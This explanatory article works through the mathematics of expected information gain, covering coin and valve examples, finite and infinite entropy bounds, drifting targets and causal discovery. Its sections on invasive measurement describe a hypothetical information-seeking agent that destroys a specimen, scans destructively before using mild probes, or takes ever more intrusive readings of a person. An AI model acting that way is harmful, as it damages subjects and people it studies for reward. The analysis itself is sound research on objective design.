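# Do information-gain objectives saturate, or do they push agents toward more invasive measurement?

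## What does an information-gain objective reward?

An information-gain objective rewards actions according to how much the agent expects to learn from them. Statisticians use such objectives to plan experiments, and AI researchers use them to make programs explore. Both fields build on a measure that Lindley (1956) proposed in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* for experimenters who wanted to learn about the world rather than make a decision.

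In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The task normally supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls this extrinsic reward and contrasts it with intrinsic reward, which an agent earns for surprise, novelty or new skill. Designers add intrinsic reward because task rewards are often so rare that an agent never finds them by chance. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, combines expected information gain with the agent's preferences about outcomes in a quantity called expected free energy.

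A probe is any action an agent takes to learn something, from reading a record to dismantling a specimen. Eventually the agent can learn little more from mild probes. It may then stop as its reward fades, or move on to probes that cost more, are more disruptive and do harm.

Not every AI system that explores has an information-gain objective. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents only sample at random from a fixed model. They would reserve the word "curious" for systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, improve those predictions from what they observe, choose actions for the improvement they expect, and retain that improvement. In their example, a curious agent studying a new material holds rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every available experiment, and runs the most informative one.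 Expected information gain measures how informative each experiment is expected to be.

### Beliefs and how far they move

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. After an observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the observation and dividing by the probability the agent as a whole gave to it (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain weight at the expense of those that predicted it badly.

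Entropy measures how unsure the agent is. For weights $p(\theta)$ on hypotheses $\theta$ it is

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain, one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely, and two bits when four are. For a fixed set of hypotheses, entropy is highest when all are equally likely.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Applied to the beliefs after a result $y$ and the beliefs before it, it gives the information gain from that result:

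$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}.$$

It is zero if the result changes nothing and positive otherwise.

### A coin that may have two heads

Suppose an agent has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The entropy of its belief about the coin is one bit. The agent can toss the coin once.

| Result | Probability of the result | Belief in "two-headed" afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain |
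|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.918 bits | 0.082 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Tails would remove all of the agent's uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit, while heads would gain it only 0.082 bits. The agent has to choose before it knows which will come up, so it weights each gain by its probability. The result is the expected information gain of the toss: 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.311 bits.

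There are two ways to write it for a probe $a$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(\theta\mid y,a)] = H[p(y\mid a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid\theta,a)].$$

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls the two readings of expected information gain inferential and predictive. The inferential reading is the expected fall in entropy about the hypotheses. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, this entropy starts at 1 bit and averages 0.689 bits after one toss, a fall of 0.311. The predictive reading is the agent's uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. The agent expects heads with probability 3/4, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. A fair coin would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss and a two-headed coin none, an average of 0.5 bits. The difference is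 again 0.311 bits.

The predictive form is often more practical, because an agent whose world model is a large neural network cannot easily compute its revised beliefs for every result it might see. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) instead train an ensemble of networks on the same experience and measure how much their predictions disagree. The expected gain is zero when all the networks predict the same probabilities, even if the results are random.

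If the first toss came up tails, the agent can learn nothing from a second. If it came up heads, the second toss has an expected gain of 0.317 bits, slightly more than the first had. The average over both cases is 0.238 bits, so before any toss the agent can expect to gain 0.549 bits from the pair. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that expected gains add up over a sequence of experiments, provided the agent updates its whole model at each step. For this coin, the sum can never exceed the agent's initial uncertainty of one bit. The expected gain per toss eventually saturates, meaning that it falls toward zero. After twenty heads in a row, the next toss has an expected gain of about a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

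The gain is an average, so a single result can leave an agent less sure than before. If the agent instead starts out 90% confident that the coin is fair, heads raises the entropy of its beliefs from 0.469 to 0.684 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs moved, is still positive, at 0.044 bits. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) points out that the fall in entropy has to be zero or more only on average. Averaged over heads and tails, the fall in entropy and the divergence are again equal, at 0.093 bits.

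The reward also depends heavily on what $\theta$ stands for. Huan and colleagues describe placing a single sensor in a square where a substance spreads from an unknown point while a current carries it along. The best spot for finding the source is markedly different from the best spot for predicting the later concentration at a chosen place. The objective rewards only information about the question somebody has fixed, so the choice of question determines which probes look worthwhile.

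### Other rewards that go by the name of curiosity

Researchers use "curiosity" for several rewards that behave differently from expected information gain.

- *Prediction error* pays for the gap between what the agent's model predicted and what happened.
- *Visit counts* pay for rarely seen situations, with a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits grows.
- *Learning progress*, or compression progress, pays for an improvement in the agent's predictions, or for a shorter description of everything it has observed.
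- *Value of information* pays for the expected improvement in a decision from knowing something before deciding.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed the first of these, a reward for a model's error, and its successor, the third, a reward for the model's improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) dates both to 1991. A theorem in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, by Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), shows the reason for the change. They measure prediction error as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it saw, and prove that expected surprisal equals expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew everything about its environment. For the first toss of the coin, the expected surprisal of 0.811 bits consists of 0.311 bits of gain and 0.5 bits of noise. Once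 the agent knows the coin is fair, it still receives a full bit of surprisal from every toss but learns nothing.

Learning progress is more closely related to information gain. *VIME* (2016), by Houthooft and colleagues, applies information gain to reinforcement learning and shows that one version of compression progress is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped.

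Value of information differs more from information gain, because it depends on consequences. *The fitness value of information* defines it as the best expected payoff with a signal minus the best expected payoff without it. For example, a decision might depend on two unknown facts. The first is a toss-up, and getting it wrong costs two cents. The second has a one in ten chance of being true, and getting it wrong costs a dollar. Learning the first yields 1 bit and saves one cent on average, while learning the second yields 0.469 bits and saves ten cents on average. An agent that maximises information gain asks about the first. The example follows a proof in *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) that, with suitable odds and stakes, the more informative question can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of what the other is worth.

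### What "invasive" can mean

Concerns about invasive measurement may be about cost to the agent in money, time or energy, disturbance of the system being measured, or harm to whoever the agent is studying. A biopsy involves all three, but they can occur separately. Buying satellite images can be expensive without disturbing anything. Crushing a stone to learn what it contains destroys it but harms nobody. Reading a stranger's diary takes little effort and leaves the diary unchanged, but still wrongs the stranger. Below, "invasiveness" covers disturbance and harm, but not cost.

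None of the three appears in the formula. Written out in full, expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_y p(y\mid\theta,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,a)}{p(y\mid a)},$$

and $p(y\mid a)$ is just the weighted average of the $p(y\mid\theta,a)$. So there are two ingredients: the agent's weights on the hypotheses, and the probability each hypothesis gives to each result. The probe $a$ matters only through those probabilities. Suppose an agent wants to know whether an animal has a certain disease, and starts at even odds. A scan that is right nine times in ten, whether or not the disease is present, has an expected gain of 0.531 bits. A dissection that is always right has an expected gain of 1 bit. If the dissection were also right only nine times in ten, the two would tie exactly, and the death of the animal would not break the tie.

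Statisticians know that information-gain objectives leave out cost. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) opens by setting experimental costs aside, as is usual in the field. *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022) warns that methods that efficiently maximise expected information gain may be poor at keeping costs down.

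Disturbance is missing for a different reason. Huan and colleagues assume that the agent's initial beliefs about $\theta$ do not depend on which experiment it picks. In effect, $\theta$ has a fixed value that a probe reveals but does not change. Reinforcement learning relaxes this a little. Elmoznino and colleagues let actions change the state of the world, but the hidden parameters that govern its behaviour stay fixed for the whole episode. Damage can then lower the agent's reward by spoiling later observations. An agent that plans ahead has this reason to spare a specimen only while it expects to learn more from it.

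Harm enters the formula only by the same accident, so somebody has to add it. The general theory that Huan and colleagues set out allows this, because the value of an experiment can be any function of the design, the result and the truth, and information gain is one choice among many. *Optimal design of dilution experiments under volume constraints* (2012) gives an example in which the experimenter gives each mouse a dose of some volume and estimates an unknown rate from which mice survive. The information criterion (a relative of expected information gain) does not count dead mice, so the paper adds one term for the mice lost and another for a spoilt experiment, in which all die or all live. The experimenter has to supply the constants that weigh these losses against the information.

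### Three possible answers

What, then, does an agent with this objective do when easy observation has little left to give?

Caron and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an information-gain bonus shrinks to zero as the agent collects data, leaving only the task reward to steer it. An agent with no task would then have no reason to prefer any action over another.

An information-gain objective may push an agent toward harsher probes. If the mild probes have an expected gain near zero and a harsher one does not, the harsher one ranks higher. The objective can favour extremes even while mild probes are still informative. Rainforth and colleagues note that when the agent's model is a straight-line relation between an input and a result, the expected gain about the line is always greatest at the ends of the input range. If the input is a drug dose, those ends are the smallest and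 largest doses available.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a source of pure noise, such as a television showing static. Exact information gain does not reward noise, but it depends on the agent's model being roughly right. Rainforth and colleagues describe cases where the model was wrong and the procedure kept making nearly the same query, which produced a poor dataset.

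An information-gain objective can both saturate and push an agent toward more invasive measurement. The total an agent can learn about its question may be finite, but the agent may still use every probe it has to learn the last of it.

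## Is there only a finite amount to learn?

An agent that chooses among a fixed list of hypotheses can expect to learn only a finite amount, at most the entropy of its initial beliefs. The proof takes four steps.

1. As with the two-headed coin, the expected gain of a probe is the average fall in entropy.
2. The result leaves the agent with new beliefs and a new entropy. The expected gain of the next probe is the average fall from there.
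3. When we add the two gains, the entropy between the probes appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting entropy minus the average entropy after both probes remains. The same cancellation works for any number of probes, even if the agent picks each one in the light of earlier results.
4. The entropy of a list of hypotheses is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the starting entropy.

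In symbols, for $n$ probes with results $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EIG}_t] = H[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}\,H[p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)]\;\le\;H[p(\theta)].$$

With eight equally likely hypotheses, the starting entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The agent can expect to gain at most that much information from all its probes combined, mild and harsh.

Suppose one of eight valves leaks. An agent that can test any group of valves at once halves the number that could be leaking with each test, so it gains 1 bit each time and finishes after three tests. An agent that must open valves one at a time may have to open seven.

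| Opening | Chance that the agent still needs it | Expected gain if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| 2 | 7/8 | 0.592 bits | 0.518 bits |
| 3 | 6/8 | 0.650 bits | 0.488 bits |
| 4 | 5/8 | 0.722 bits | 0.451 bits |
| 5 | 4/8 | 0.811 bits | 0.406 bits |
| 6 | 3/8 | 0.918 bits | 0.344 bits |
| 7 | 2/8 | 1 bit | 0.250 bits |

The last column adds up to 3 bits, apart from rounding. But during an unlucky search, the expected gain from the next opening rises each time, from 0.544 bits to 1. So a probe can be worth more than the one before it, even though the total is limited. The limit does cap the number of worthwhile probes. The agent can expect to make at most 300 probes with an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits each, because together they can't be expected to yield more than 3 bits.

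The ceiling is an average that the agent computes from its own beliefs, so a single run can exceed it. An agent that gives one hypothesis a 1% chance and its only rival 99% has a starting entropy of 0.081 bits. If the unlikely hypothesis is true, the agent gains 6.64 bits by becoming certain of it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, allow for this when they use the ceiling to prove that their agent, Inq, stops exploring. Inq mostly pursues a task reward but sometimes follows an exploratory plan, with a probability proportional to the plan's expected gain, up to a cap. In the true world, the expected total gain is at most the starting entropy divided by the weight Inq first gave to that world. That limit is about 8 bits in the 1% example. It is finite as long as the starting entropy is finite and the true world started with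 nonzero weight, so Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero.

Gains also add up only in expectation, as Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Planning to Be Surprised*. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, for a learner that began by expecting the three to be about equally common. The sum of the gains from single samples climbed steadily, while the divergence between the learner's current and starting beliefs went up and down, and the gap between the two became large. A sample can move beliefs back toward where they started, and the learner then counts a gain both for moving away and for returning.

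### An agent that only wants to learn

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gather information about its world. Each of its hypotheses, written $\nu$, is a complete world, meaning a rule that gives the probability of every possible observation after any history of actions and observations. The agent's forecast, $\xi$, is the average of the forecasts of all these worlds, weighted by the probability it assigns to each world.

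The value of a plan $\pi$ after a history $h$ is

$$V(\pi\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\;\mathrm{KL}_m\!\left(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\mid h\right),$$

where $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the agent's current belief in $\nu$ and $m$ is the last time step it cares about. To compute it, the agent takes each world in turn and measures how far that world's forecast under the plan lies from its own. It then averages these distances by belief. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the result equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore maximises expected information gain over a whole plan, and it will take several uninformative steps to reach an informative place. According to Aslanides and colleagues, it differs from an ordinary Bayesian reward-seeker only in its utility function.

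An earlier design by Orseau maximised the entropy of the agent's forecasts instead. The two designs agree in a world without randomness, where only ignorance can make a result unpredictable, but they differ in a world with noise. If a tile shows one of 256 patterns at random, an entropy-seeker expects 8 bits from every look at it, forever. The knowledge-seeking agent may look for a while to find out whether the tile really is random. After that, every world it still believes in gives the same forecast for the tile, so every distance in the sum is zero.

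*AIXIjs* (2017) shows the difference in a grid world with a noise source next to the agent's starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the noise constantly, while the knowledge-seeking agent explores normally.

The knowledge-seeking agent also learns about actions it does not take. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) contrast it with a reward-seeking Bayesian agent, which learns the value of its own policy but generally not what other actions would have led to. The limit on how much there is to learn helps explain the difference. If an untried action would still separate the remaining hypotheses, it has a positive expected information gain, so an agent that seeks only information has a reason to try it. Once even the best plan has an expected gain near zero, so does every other plan. The hypotheses the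 agent still considers plausible must then agree about the result of every available action, including the invasive ones. The agent will have learned some of these results by trying the actions and others from less invasive measurements.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. If it got stuck somewhere with nothing left to learn, it would lose all its later gains.

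The reward can also fade while the agent is still ignorant. If the agent destroys the only specimen, the expected gain from studying it drops to zero, even if questions remain. Long-run guarantees can be weak. In an extreme example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives no reward afterwards still satisfies their definition of long-run optimality, because no policy could do better from that point on.

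### Starting beliefs with infinite entropy

The proof assumes a finite starting entropy. An endless list of hypotheses can have infinite entropy, even though the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a group of 4 hypotheses, 1/4 to a group of 16, 1/8 to a group of 256, 1/16 to a group of 65,536, and so on, squaring the group size each time and spreading the probability evenly within each group. Identifying one hypothesis within these groups takes 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits respectively. Weighted by its probability, each group adds 1 bit to the entropy, and since there are infinitely many groups, the total is infinite.

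Theorists often give a knowledge-seeking agent starting beliefs of this kind. Following Ray Solomonoff, they weight each world by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Simple worlds get most of the weight, but every computable world gets some. In *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, Tadaki (2008) proves that such weights have infinite entropy when the hypotheses are finite strings of bits.

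The proof is by contradiction. If the entropy were finite, multiplying each string's weight by its $K$ and rescaling would give another valid set of weights that a computer can approximate from below. Solomonoff-type weights are universal, which means that no such set can exceed them by more than a constant factor. But the new weights exceed them by a factor proportional to $K$, which has no upper limit. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the entropy is also infinite for a version that limits the programs' running time, so programs that run too long to check are not the only cause.

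Cohen and colleagues make the entropy finite by changing the starting beliefs. They use weights proportional to $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, which penalises long programs slightly more. The ceiling then depends on the designer's choice of $\varepsilon$, and it rises without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, even though the world the agent faces stays the same.

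Leike and Hutter limit the agent's lifetime instead. A probe with 256 distinguishable results has an expected gain of at most 8 bits, because the agent cannot learn more about the world than it learns from the result. An agent that uses this probe once per step can expect to gain at most 8,000 bits over 1,000 steps, whatever it believed at the start.

Discounting, which counts later gains for less, usually works too. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, 8 bits at every step add up to a discounted total of 800. This makes the agent's plans comparable, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to stop, because each new day can still offer as much information as the last.

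Sun and colleagues construct a case in which discounting fails. An agent faces a growing row of slot machines. The $n$th machine has $n$ possible outcomes, and the expected gain from its first pull grows like $\log n$. If new machines arrive fast enough, the best available gain grows faster than any fixed discount can shrink it. They conclude that the total information in the environment, or at least its growth rate, must have a limit.

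Entropy is an average over possible worlds, so it can be infinite even though the amount to learn about each world is finite. The agent gives any history at least $w$ times its probability in the true world, where $w$ is the agent's initial weight on that world. The agent's total surprisal can therefore exceed that of an observer who knew the true world by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If the shortest program for the world is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff-type weights limit the excess to about 1,000 bits. When the entropy is infinite, no single bound covers every world.

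### Quantities that vary continuously

Many unknowns can take a continuous range of values. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and the agent starts out considering them all equally likely. The expected gains still add up, but step 4 of the proof fails because the entropy of a continuous quantity can fall below zero. It keeps falling without limit as the agent learns more decimal places.

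After $n$ tosses, the agent knows the coin's bias to within a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is roughly equivalent to dividing the range of possible biases into $\sqrt{n}$ cells and finding the right one, which takes $\log_2\sqrt{n}=\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. Sun and colleagues use the same coin to show that the expected total information gain grows logarithmically, and so without limit, for an agent that lives forever and does not discount future gains.

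| Tosses so far | Expected total gain | Expected gain from the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 bits | about 0.007 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.0 bits | about 0.00007 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 bits | about 0.0000007 bits |

Each hundredfold increase in data adds another 3.3 bits. With $d$ unknown parameters instead of one, the total grows roughly as $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$, provided the data depend on all of them and the predictions change smoothly as the parameters change. With ten parameters, each hundredfold increase adds about 33 bits. After $n$ observations, the next one adds about $0.72\,d/n$ bits, so the expected gain per observation approaches zero even though the total grows without limit.

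An agent estimating a coin's bias can always look for another decimal place unless someone fixes how precise the answer has to be. If it only has to find the bias to the nearest thousandth, it has about a thousand hypotheses, which puts a ceiling of about 10 bits on what it can learn.

### How long the reward takes to fade

The coin has a single unknown number, but an agent in a changing environment may have to learn a whole function that gives what happens next for every situation and action. The proof by Caron and colleagues that an information-gain bonus fades covers this case. In their model, the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $f$ is an unknown function. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and has the same spread for every state and action.

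Their theorem requires the function to stay the same throughout, and it has two main conditions. The agent's starting beliefs must give some weight to functions arbitrarily close to the true one, and the data must be sufficient to distinguish the true function from alternatives that are not close to it. Under these conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true function, so another observation changes them little.

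A further theorem gives the rate

$$n^{-1/(2+|\mathcal{X}|/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of dimensions of the states and actions together, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth $f$ is. Roughly speaking, $\alpha$ counts how many times one can differentiate the function before it becomes jagged. For this theorem Caron and colleagues also assume a particular family of starting beliefs, a Gaussian process matched to the function's smoothness.

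The rougher the world, the less the agent can infer from each observation about the points around it. More dimensions also mean more space to cover. To make the expression ten times smaller, the agent needs $10^{\,2+|\mathcal{X}|/\alpha}$ times as much data.

| Dimensions | Smoothness $\alpha$ | Rate | Data needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as much |
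| 2 | 1/2 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1 million times as much |
| 10 | 10 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as much |
| 10 | 1 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 1 trillion times as much |

The figures in the table are probably too high. Caron and colleagues derive the rate for an agent that samples passively or at random, and they note that choosing observations actively can sometimes improve on it. The rate also describes how fast beliefs about $f$ converge to the truth, and the gain may fall faster than that. For the coin, the margin of error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the gain from the next toss shrinks as the square of that, $1/n$. If the same holds here, the figure in the last row falls from a trillion to a million.

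Even so, a million times as much data is more than many agents will ever collect. An agent in an irregular world with many variables could therefore keep earning reward for as long as it runs, even if the reward provably fades in the end.

### A target that keeps changing

The results so far concern fixed facts, but a person's mood, health and plans change. Yesterday's reading of someone's stress level is partly out of date today, so an agent can learn something by measuring it again.

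Suppose a quantity varies continuously, and the agent's current belief about it is a bell curve with variance $P$. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) A sensor gives a reading that equals the true value plus independent noise of variance $R$. Before looking, the agent's uncertainty about the reading has variance $P+R$. If it knew the true value, only the noise would remain, with variance $R$. The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the expected gain is

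$$\mathrm{EIG}=\tfrac12\log_2(P+R)-\tfrac12\log_2 R=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{R}\right).$$

If the quantity never changes, each reading shrinks $P$, so the next is expected to provide less information. The expected total information gain after $n$ readings is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+nP_0/R)$, where $P_0$ is the initial variance. This total grows logarithmically, as it does for the coin.

If the quantity drifts at random, the agent's variance grows by an amount $Q$ between readings. $P$ is then at least $Q$ before the next reading, however good the earlier ones were, so the expected gain never drops below $\tfrac12\log_2(1+Q/R)$. With $Q=1$ and $R=1$, the variance before each reading settles at 1.62 and the expected gain settles at 0.69 bits per reading, however long the agent continues.

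The information gain grows without limit as the sensor improves. In the table, the current uncertainty stays at $P=1$ while the standard deviation of the noise is repeatedly halved.

| Standard deviation of the noise | $R$ | Expected gain per reading | Added by the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.161 bits | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 bits | 0.339 bits |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.161 bits | 0.661 bits |
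| 1/4 | 1/16 | 2.044 bits | 0.883 bits |
| 1/8 | 1/64 | 3.011 bits | 0.967 bits |
| 1/16 | 1/256 | 4.003 bits | 0.992 bits |

Halving the standard deviation divides $R$ by four. Once $P/R$ is large, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and each halving adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 4=1$ bit.

For a fixed quantity, halving the sensor's noise adds at most 1 bit to the agent's lifetime total, and the agent could get the same benefit by taking four times as many readings with the old sensor. For a drifting quantity, halving the noise adds about 1 bit to every reading once the readings are precise. The agent can't make up this difference by collecting readings for longer, because old readings become outdated as the quantity changes. When the target is a person, a less noisy instrument is often more intrusive, such as a blood test in place of a questionnaire.

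More frequent readings raise the gain as well. Suppose a person's stress level drifts by a variance of 1 per day and the sensor has $R=1$. One reading a day yields 0.69 bits. If the agent takes a hundred readings a day, the drift between readings has a variance of 0.01 and each reading yields about 0.072 bits, but together they yield 7.2 bits a day. This assumes that the noise is independent across readings.

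The agent keeps seeking more measurement partly because stress is treated as a number with endlessly many decimal places. If the agent only has to say which of eight moods a person is in, no reading can yield more than 3 bits, however good the sensor. But if the mood changes to a new random one each day, the agent can gain 3 bits every day. Entropy still limits the total over any fixed period, but the limit rises as the period gets longer because there are more possible sequences of moods.

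Whether an agent keeps getting reward from measuring a person's changing moods depends on what its hypotheses are about. The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues tries to learn which world it is in, and each possible world can contain randomness. Once it has learned the rule by which moods change, today's mood is only noise to it, and reading it brings no reward. An agent whose objective covers the current state of its target is rewarded for every fresh reading, so it can keep learning about the same person indefinitely.

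## What does an information seeker do when cheap data run out?

An agent that maximises expected information gain moves to stronger probes when mild observation can no longer reduce its uncertainty about its target, and stops only when no available probe can. We can see why by dividing that uncertainty into the part that mild observation can reduce, the part that only stronger probes can, and the part that no probe can.

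Write $\theta$ for the target, $M$ for the results of unlimited mild observation and $S$ for the results of the stronger probes. Then

$$H[\theta]=I(\theta;M)+I(\theta;S\mid M)+H[\theta\mid M,S].$$

$I$ is mutual information, another name for expected information gain. $I(\theta;M)$ is the cheap-data ceiling, the most that unlimited mild observation could reveal on average. $I(\theta;S\mid M)$ is what the stronger probes would add to an agent that already had all the mild data. $H[\theta\mid M,S]$ is the uncertainty that would remain after every probe.

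As an agent learns nearly all that mild data can reveal about $\theta$, its expected gain from more mild data falls toward zero, but its expected gain from stronger probes may not. For example, if $I(\theta;S\mid M)$ is half a bit, the agent can still expect to gain half a bit from stronger probes after exhausting the mild data.

What an agent cannot learn depends on its instruments. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* gives two models of three measured variables that predict the same results for every possible experiment on those three. An experiment that also controlled two further variables would distinguish the models. An agent that gains access to those two variables therefore has something new to learn, even if it had already learned all it could from experiments on the other three.

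### Records, an interview and a destructive scan

Suppose a trait has 16 equally likely values, so the agent starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. Records reveal 2 bits, an interview reveals 1 more, and a scan that destroys the specimen reveals all 4.

| What the agent has done | Values left | Gain from records | Gain from interview | Gain from scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
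| Read the records | 4 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Read the records and held the interview | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Scanned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Records and interviews can provide at most 3 bits in total. Once the agent has those, consulting either source again has an expected gain of zero, while the scan still offers 1 bit, so the agent scans. It would even destroy the specimen to gain a thousandth of a bit if no other action offered more.

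The agent also has no reason to begin with the mild probes. The scan has the highest expected gain at the start, so an agent that looks only one step ahead scans immediately. An agent that plans ahead and counts all gains equally is indifferent, since it collects 4 bits either way. If it has any preference for learning sooner, it scans first. For example, if each step counts for 10% less than the one before, scanning first is worth 4, while records, interview and scan in that order are worth 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71. After scanning first, the agent gains nothing more from the records or the interview.

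Gradual escalation therefore needs another cause, such as a penalty for using the scan, a rule against using it early, or a delay before it becomes available. Without one, an agent that maximises only information gain may use its most invasive measurement while easily collected data are still plentiful.

A designer can also cause the switch to harsher measurement by trying to keep an agent curious. In active inference, a curiosity weight sets how much a bit of information counts against the expected penalty for unwelcome results. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curiosity is Knowledge* that, under certain conditions, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if this weight is at least as large as the lowest available penalty per bit. Suppose a mild probe has a penalty of 0.1 and gains 0.5 bits, or 0.2 per bit, while a harsh probe has a penalty of 5 and gains 1 bit. A weight of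 0.2 is then enough, and the agent chooses the mild probe. Once the mild probe gains only 0.01 bits, its penalty rises to 10 per bit, while the harsh probe's is still 5. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to raise the weight to 5, and at that weight the agent chooses the harsh probe over the mild one.

Li and colleagues suggest raising the weight when expected gains are small, but they recommend lowering it over time for tasks that also involve optimisation. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a schedule that raises the weight when useful information is scarce and lowers it as the agent nears a desired level of knowledge.

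### Cause and effect

Causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data, gives an exact example of a limit on what an agent can learn from cheap data. Suppose two yes-or-no quantities match nine times in ten. One causes the other, but the agent considers both directions equally likely. If yes and no are equally common for each quantity, both directions predict the same records: 45% double yes, 45% double no, and 5% for each kind of mismatch. A million more records would therefore have zero expected information gain about the direction.

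The agent can learn the causal direction by intervening. If the agent sets the first quantity itself, the second will match the first 90% of the time if the first is the cause, but only 50% of the time if the first is the effect. One such trial is expected to yield 0.147 bits, and with enough trials the total approaches 1 bit.

Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, works through a case with three variables, in which straight-line relations and bell-curve noise connect $X$, $Y$ and $W$. Three causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to their direct effects) fit the same passive data:

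- $X \to Y \to W$
- $X \leftarrow Y \to W$
- $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow W$

The three graphs differ in what would happen if $X$ were changed, since $W$ would respond in the first graph but not in the other two. An experiment on $Y$ separates all three, because only $W$ responds in the first graph, both $X$ and $W$ in the second, and only $X$ in the third. If the graphs are equally likely, enough trials of this one experiment yield $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

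Graphs like these belong to the same Markov equivalence class, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. (Two variables are conditionally independent if one carries no information about the other once certain other variables are known.) *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) states that passive data identify a causal graph without loops only up to its class, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the distributions.

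The size of the class determines how much is left for interventions to reveal, and a class with only one graph leaves nothing. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counted the classes for up to ten variables and found that the most common size was one graph. There were about 0.267 classes per graph, or fewer than four graphs per class on average.

That average gives every graph equal weight, and most graphs are dense with arrows. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, argue that useful real-world causal structures are more likely to be sparse. They prove that the expected size of the class grows exponentially with the number of variables if each variable has only a few links on average, and also for random graphs that allow hidden common causes or feedback loops. Without loops or hidden causes,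 the largest class for $n$ variables has $n!$ members, or 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables. An agent that thought those graphs equally likely would still need 21.8 bits to identify the right one after unlimited passive observation.

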